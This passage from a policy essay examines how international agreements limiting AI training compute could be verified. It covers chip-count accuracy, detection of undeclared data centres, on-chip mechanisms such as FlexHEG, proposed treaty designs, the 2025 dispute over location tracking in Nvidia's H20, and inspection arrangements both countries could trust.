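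China could not use this system to check American chips, because the bill exempts chips in the United States and Commerce would hold the only copy of the registry. The system would also give the United States no information about chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. An agreement could still reuse some of the methods, since the same servers and software could check a shared list if both countries put all their chips on it.

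### How accurate does the count have to be?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the United States and China ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and one of them has 10 million H100-class chips. If the count is 5% out, 500,000 chips are unaccounted for. The time they would need for a forbidden run is easy to work out:

- Each chip does about 10^15 operations a second at peak.
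- At 40% use, 500,000 chips do 2 × 10^20 operations a second.
- 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days.

Put more generally, the number of days is about 2.9 million divided by the number of missing chips.

| Error in the count | Missing chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 6 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 290 days |

If the other country wanted six months' warning, no more than about 16,000 chips, or 0.16% of the total, could be missing. A higher ceiling would make this easier. If the ceiling were 10^27 operations, 500,000 missing chips would take about 58 days to reach it, compared with less than an hour and a half if it were 10^24.

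Outsiders' current estimates are far less accurate than this. ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's total compute is more than two and a half times its low estimate.

An official count could be much better. A nuclear inspector has to measure liquids and powders, so some error is unavoidable. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, and Nvidia and TSMC know roughly how many they have made. The hard cases are chips that owners say they have scrapped, chips that changed hands without a record, and chips from Chinese factories whose output outsiders can only estimate. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, which would be easier than searching for them later. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

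The example also assumes the worst case. Clerical errors or broken parts might explain most of the missing chips, though an honest government would find that hard to prove. The six-day figure applies only if all 500,000 chips are in one place and working together.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A cluster of 500,000 H100s would be hard to conceal. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw about 350 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station supplies. Ansari notes that energy use can reveal large clusters and that infrared images can pick up the heat from an undeclared data centre. But electricity use can't show whether a cluster is training AI or simulating weather, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such detection.

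A cheater could spread the chips among 100 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 3.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. But each site alone would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. To go faster, the sites would have to train one model together over long-distance connections, which has traditionally been too slow. Methods that need less communication are improving. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and one such run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Those models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the methods will keep up with the frontier. If they do, an agreement will have to shift heavily from looking for large buildings to counting chips.

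### Telling what the chips are doing

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and these records can reveal a large training run. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but even at that accuracy most of the jobs it flags could be innocent. If a country had 1,000 large computing jobs, 10 of them undeclared training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 innocent jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a company that is trying to disguise its work.

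Inspectors could check a declared training run with a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed. The chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. Inspectors later choose some of these points, repeat the training between them and see whether they get the same result. A match would show that the developer did the training it declared. The repeated training would have to run on computers that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet worked out a version that is both secure and efficient.

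Belfield describes another of Shavit's ideas, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip is idle, as it is supposed to be, it can solve the puzzle at once, but if it is busy with a secret training run, it answers late. From a late answer, the auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is doing.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could alter their readings through the chip's software.

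### Designs for a treaty

Several groups have tried to combine such tools into an agreement. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement starts from the existing export controls and adds to them in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Inspectors track each chip from owner to owner and carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers add features to the chips themselves.
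4. The system monitors whether countries follow international rules on frontier AI.

An agreement that rewards compliance with access to the best chips suits countries that have to import them. It works less well for China, which already makes many of its own and would have less reason to join as Huawei's chips improved.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. They combine chip registries, customer checks and production quotas with chips that stop working after a certain number of operations. Most of their mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and don't assume that governments are willing.

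MIRI's 2025 draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Coalition members would track chips and check how owners use them. MIRI thinks the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but says they currently lack the will. The plan would need an especially accurate count of chips because MIRI wants to limit training runs to far below the size of the largest current ones.

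Two studies from 2025 focus on verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative examined several possible agreements, reasoning that states may refuse to sign what they can't check. A RAND team led by Mauricio Baker identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed, the others might still catch a cheater. The team cautioned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

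The most ambitious hardware idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Ansari describes, drawing on work by James Petrie and colleagues. Engineers would seal an AI chip and a small guarantee processor inside a case. The processor would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip and count the chip's operations. It could then certify that a company had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or its data. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

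*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that strong FlexHEGs would make location verification unnecessary, because governments could enforce the rules wherever a chip was. But Petrie and colleagues say good physical security could take several years to develop. It is also unknown how much the FlexHEG's processor would slow the chip down.

### What is feasible now

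Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. His ratings include:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, rough monitoring of electricity, inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software, customer checks |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEGs, hardware off-switches |
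| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

He concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in 2026, the controls would be widespread by the early 2030s. Even then, older chips would be a problem. If the world's compute doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would still make up about 6% of the total after four years, more than the 5% in the counting example.

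Researchers disagree even about how soon location checks could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts them two to four years away, while *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists them among the methods that policymakers could introduce in about a year. The estimates may differ partly because the papers consider different opponents. A smuggler who wants to resell chips cheaply probably won't open each one in a laboratory, but a government breaking a treaty might.

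Ansari thinks treaty hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is a sensible standard, since even a powerful state would struggle to open thousands of chips one by one without leaving traces. But the standard doesn't address a state that designs the chips and could hide a weakness in all of them at once.

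### The H20 dispute

Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025, and in July the White House called for the use of location features in its AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including location tracking. According to a passage that readers quoted under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the Chinese side said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely.

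Nvidia strongly denied putting back doors in its chips. It later said that Fleet Intelligence can only read data from a chip and that "there is no kill switch", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Some software experts agree that a company can add location checks without making its chips less secure.

Beijing's suspicion is reasonable, though it may have exaggerated its fears because it was also keeping out H20s to help Chinese chipmakers. American politicians were publicly discussing how to track Nvidia's chips at the time, and some want to go further. Foster has said that next year he will propose that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect. Whoever issued the licences could then stop the chips from working by refusing to renew them, which is close to what the regulator had asked Nvidia about.

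Location data also has a military use. Under the deterrence plan that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, rivals would sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, and they could use a complete list of chip locations to find targets. Each government would therefore want to see the other's list while keeping its own secret.

If Huawei put meters in its chips and China reported the readings, American officials would likewise have no reason to believe them.

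### Tools that both sides could trust

The usual proposal is to publish the designs. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that engineers in any country could look for weaknesses, and Nvidia has said it will publish the code of Fleet Intelligence. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors could check by taking apart a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips had a hidden change, a sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the change under a microscope, and might miss a very small one. Nvidia is also unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI chip.

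The two countries could instead make the monitoring devices together, perhaps in a third country. A guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, so an older factory could probably make it, and engineers from both sides could watch the production. Current American export controls would complicate this, since they aim to keep chipmaking technology from China. Alternatively, each side could make its own device and attach it to the other's machines, and an alarm from either device would lead to an inspection. Each government would have to let its rival put electronics inside its most valuable data centres. Several governments could also share control of an off-switch, but one of them might block repairs or renewals during a dispute.

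Inspections need no new chips, and Ansari rates them as usable now. They take a lot of work but are probably feasible. If 10 million chips were spread among 200 large sites, about 90 inspectors, working in teams of five, could spend a week at each site every quarter. The bigger weakness is the time between visits. A site with 50,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, which would fit between two quarterly inspections. Inspectors would need logs they could trust, or cameras and meters that stayed behind, and that would again raise the question of who made the equipment.

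There is a partial precedent from the Cold War. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped settle a dispute over whose measuring method to trust. A similar trial for AI could begin with one declared data centre in each country and equipment that both sides had examined. The United States would then have to let Chinese inspectors count chips in a place like Texas, where Huizenga's bill exempts every chip from the checks it would impose abroad.
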